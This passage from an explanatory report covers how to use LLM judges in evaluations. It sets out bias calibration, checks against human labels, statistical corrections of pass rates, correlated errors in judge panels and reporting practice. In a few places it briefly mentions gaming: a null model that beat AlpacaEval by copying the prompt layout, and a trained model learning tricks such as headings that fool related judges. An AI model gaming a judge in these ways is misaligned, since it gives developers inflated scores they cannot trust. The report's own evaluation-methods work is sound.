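Telling CaLLM which answer was longer still helped, reducing the remaining error for length by a further 32% on average and by almost half on the largest dataset. A developer who already suspects a bias should therefore give CaLLM information about it.

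The biases named in these tests were position, length and model family, so the evidence for citations, gender and formatting is indirect. Rare cues are particularly difficult because the algorithm can't learn how people respond to invented handbooks from a handful of examples. CaLLM's largest gains came on the largest datasets, which have more than 50,000 comparisons each, while the smallest has 709. CaLLM could also miss new tricks that attackers invent after the researchers have collected the votes.

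CaLLM calibrates the judge to human votes, so it should keep preferences that people share. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time in some group, the corrected judge should be 60% confident in that answer. This also makes the method unsuitable for correcting people's own mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers report too few factual errors in assertive answers, and a judge calibrated on such votes would learn to overlook those errors too. Catching them requires something to check the claim against, such as a source or a reference answer.

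## Running an evaluation with an imperfect judge

A biased judge can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong and on which kinds of answers. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives acceptable advice about storing food. It has 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, some of them about bread, and wants an LLM judge to mark each one pass or fail.

### Setting up the judge

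The company first has to decide what counts as an acceptable answer. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. The company needs a rule for such cases, such as failing any answer that would spoil the food if followed.

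The judge also has to see the behavior that the criteria cover, so judging an agent requires a record of what it did. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* describes a test by Google with 11 prompts, in which a judge saw only a coding agent's final messages and wrongly marked three runs as failures. An agent may check a command before running it, as the criteria require, but not mention the check in its final message.

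The prompt should leave out the author, date and model name unless the task depends on them. These labels affect judges' verdicts, usually without the judges mentioning them. The writing style may still reveal the author.

Separating each answer from the instructions in a clearly marked block is sensible but less well tested. The null model that beat AlpacaEval copied the prompt's layout, so markers an attacker can predict may offer little protection.

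Worked examples in the prompt can make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small Llama model judge the same 200 answers to questions about videos, using different sets of four examples. With two acceptances and two rejections, the model accepted about 55% of the answers, close to the 56.5% that people accepted. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86%. Using more rejections than acceptances didn't make it stricter. The set with three acceptances also covered a different mix of questions, which may explain part of the jump, but balancing the examples takes no extra work.

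### Checking the judge against people

Next, the company has people label another 200 of the chatbot's answers and runs the judge on the same 200. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which an AI's suggestions made crowd workers' labels more like the AI's but didn't make the workers any faster. The AI then scored better when researchers tested it against those labels.

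The number of people who should label each answer depends on the question. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports simulations based on five sets of human ratings. When only the majority view matters, labeling many answers with a few raters each works better. Capturing the range of opinion, for instance on whether a joke is offensive, takes more than ten raters per answer. The advice about bread needs only a few, since most people who know the facts will agree.

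A judge can get many answers wrong even if its pass rate matches the human one. In the test by Ahmad and colleagues, the judge with one of the balanced sets of examples accepted 55.5% of answers, one percentage point less than people did. Yet it wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42, an error rate of 41%.

The percentage of answers on which a judge agrees with people can mislead too. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, 14 LLM judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught less than 25% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% agrees with people 89% of the time, even though it misses most of the errors. Its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.25. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments and also concluded that percentage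 agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad.

The company should therefore record two rates. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. Suppose people accept 120 of the 200 answers. The judge passes 108 of these and fails 64 of the other 80, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80.

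### Correcting the pass rate

The judge then passes 620 of the 1,000 unlabelled answers. Some of these are good answers that it recognised, and the rest are bad answers that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

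For the chatbot, this is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. The estimate corresponds to these numbers of answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Unacceptable | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The raw rate is only two points too high because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out in this case. If 90% of the answers were acceptable, the same judge would pass only 83%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw scores are too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. With these error rates, the switch happens when two thirds of the answers are acceptable. Raw scores also understate the differences between systems, so two systems 10 points apart would appear only 7 points apart.

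The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the company has estimated the error rates from a small sample. In a simple form, the variance is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge has marked n unlabelled answers, and people have labelled m₁ answers as acceptable and m₀ as unacceptable. The company's 95% interval runs from about 52% to 68%. Having the judge mark another 100,000 answers would only narrow it to 53–67%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

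Those 200 labels would also give an interval of 53% to 67% without the judge. The correction is therefore useful mainly when the judge is more accurate than this one, or when the company can reuse the labels for several systems.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, so most evaluations would need more labels for the same precision.

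Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the labels, and the best value here is about 0.6. The judge passed 62% of both the sample and the full set, so the estimate stays at 60%. If it had passed 65% of the full set, the estimate would rise to about 62%. The same 200 labels now give an interval of about 55% to 65%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found this method more precise than the older correction. However, the method needs labelled answers from every system under test.

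### When the correction makes things worse

The older correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption and uses 164 labelled pairs of points from different reviewers to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

Suppose the company also tests a second chatbot. Its answers are acceptable 60% of the time too, but it uses headings and bold type, which make the judge more lenient towards bad answers. Specificity falls to 0.65, and the observed rate becomes

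0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.68

If the company applies the error rates from the first chatbot, it gets (0.68 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or about 0.69. The two chatbots are equally good, but their raw scores differ by 6 points, and this correction widens the gap to 9 points because it divides by 0.70. Using the judge's specificity on the second chatbot's answers gives the correct result, (0.68 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.60.

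Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more serious case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

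Separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval from the older formula ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. When a judge is this poor, it is best to use a different judge or rely on human labels. The study covers only two small models and a few school subjects, so it shows that the correction can fail badly but doesn't establish how often.

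The company can test in advance whether cues such as headings affect the judge. It adds headings to labelled answers, both acceptable and unacceptable, and runs the judge again to see whether its sensitivity or specificity changes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that several cues raised judges' accuracy on code when they favoured the correct solution and lowered it sharply when they favoured the wrong one. The test covers only the cues the company thought of, so the company still needs labelled answers from the second chatbot.

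The correction also doesn't help when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that found only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people had identified. If a judge catches a fifth of all failures and flags none of 1,000 answers, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. But if it can't recognise the kind of failure that occurs, the rate could be anything, and finding out which case applies requires human labels.

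### Why several judges help less than expected

A company that distrusts one judge might use several and take the majority verdict. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. If they all overrate answers with headings, they will all pass the same bad answers, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that those answers are good.

The correlation ρ between two judges' errors is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. The average of n equally reliable votes is then as precise as the average of this many independent votes:

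effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 5 / 3, or about 1.7 votes. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of judges can exceed 2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation in real panels:

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
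| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. On one dataset, a panel of 11 strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and got 91.5% of pairs right, while the three frontier models got 93.3%. On another dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate.

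Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, an evaluator may treat the verdicts as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that on one type of question, counting verdicts this way produced a statistically significant difference in 28% of tests where counting each pair once did not. On mathematics questions, this almost never happened.

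Kohli's panel of nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were checked against the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time. People disagree on many of these questions, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on an ordinary test of answer pairs. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel, but a company needs labelled examples to know which judge is best.

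Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The paper's predictions of panel accuracy are better evidence than these scores, because Qwen3-1.7B did worse than guessing, and independent votes would have lowered its accuracy. A formula that assumed independent votes was typically off by 8 to 9 points, while one that allowed for the correlation was off by less than 1.

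*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But two judges may also agree because both are right, so interpreting the correlation requires labels. Other results suggest that more sophisticated voting helps only modestly. The established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers. Human labels seem to be more useful. AICET used five labelled datasets to correct judges' scores and roughly halved the largest error of the best 14-model panel.

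Disagreement is still useful for deciding which answers people should check. Kohli describes Trust or Escalate, a 2025 method that uses one judge's confidence to decide when to ask a person, with mathematical guarantees. But checking only low-confidence verdicts would miss confident mistakes, and some cues, such as citations, can reverse confident verdicts. The company should therefore also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. If people find no errors in a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 6%.

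### Replacing the judge

When the company switches to a newer judge, the chatbot's score may change even if its answers don't. The new judge may be more accurate, or it may have different biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive models in two families, in 18 tests across three datasets of answer pairs. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B produced a statistically reliable gain, on two of the datasets. On one of these, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the three MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference on any dataset, and no judge was best on all three.

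The company should therefore keep its labelled answers, run the old and new judges on them, and judge the full set again before comparing scores. If the chatbot is updated, the company has to label a fresh sample, because the new answers may contain new kinds of mistakes or a new layout.

The software that reads a judge's verdicts can also change the score. In experiments where judges debated each other, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the debate. Unreadable verdicts can be common. In the code tests by Zhao and colleagues, one general Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time, while a Qwen model specialised in code did so 99% of the time. The company should save the raw replies and report how many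 the software couldn't read.

### Google's advice of October 2026

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends checking LLM judges by repeating judgments of the same output, comparing the judge with experts using a measure that corrects for chance, giving each criterion its own evaluator, and running at least two different models.

Comparing the judge with experts has the strongest support. Repeating judgments reveals random changes but not a consistent bias, such as always preferring headings. Google recommends separate evaluators to stop good formatting from raising the score for accuracy. Separate evaluators did better than a single judge on inequality proofs, but that experiment doesn't show whether they prevent this problem.

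Google also suggests that comparing two models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. This can work if only one of them gets worse. But at the correlation found among the three frontier models, two judges count as only about 1.3 independent votes, so their agreement does little to rule out shared errors.

In separate advice that month, Google recommended that experts define the correct behaviour for a fixed set of tasks, and that developers keep testing against this set as models and tools change. ITmedia presents this as a lesson from Google's own development work, not as the result of a controlled comparison. It is still good advice, because the studies of changing judges and systems also support it.

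### Reporting the result

The company could report that the judge passed 62% of 1,000 answers and the corrected rate was 60%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 68%. It should add that the judge's sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.80, based on 200 labelled answers from the same chatbot. Fiedler also recommends stating whether several systems shared one set of labels and, if so, how much the judge's error rates differed between systems. The report should also give the exact judge, the prompt and how ties were treated, so that others can repeat the evaluation.

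### Rankings, training rewards and decisions about people

In a ranking, errors that affect every system equally do less harm than errors that favour one of them. The checks should therefore use labelled answers from each system, or at least from those close together in the ranking. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models from 2024 and found that judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent systems in an AlpacaEval top ten. Changing which judges were on the panel changed 18.5% of the pairwise results.

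It makes sense to exclude judges related to the competitors and to treat small gaps as ties. More data won't fix a biased ranking. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) warn in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* that benchmarks with LLM judges can produce rankings that look very certain but are largely noise.

When the judge supplies a training reward, correcting the average doesn't help, because the model learns from each verdict. The judge's error rates also change as the model changes. If the chatbot learns to use headings and the judge's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the chatbot's pass rate rises from 62% to 68% even though its advice is no better. Developers should have people label new answers at regular intervals during training and look mainly for bad answers that pass, since training makes those more common. Adding a second LLM judge is not enough, because a model can learn tricks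 that fool related judges too.

A decision about a person depends on a single verdict. If the 1,000 answers were job applications, the correction would show that the judge had rejected about 60 suitable applicants, but not which ones. The employer should compare the judge's sensitivity between groups. If it is 0.90 for women and 0.80 for men, the judge rejects suitable men twice as often as suitable women. The employer would need labels for about 200 suitable applicants of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Swapping the names on identical applications takes fewer labels but measures only the effect of the name.

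Even equal error rates don't help an applicant whom the judge has wrongly rejected, so a person who can overrule the judge should review the application. The reviewer should decide before seeing the judge's verdict, because people tend to follow an AI's suggestion.
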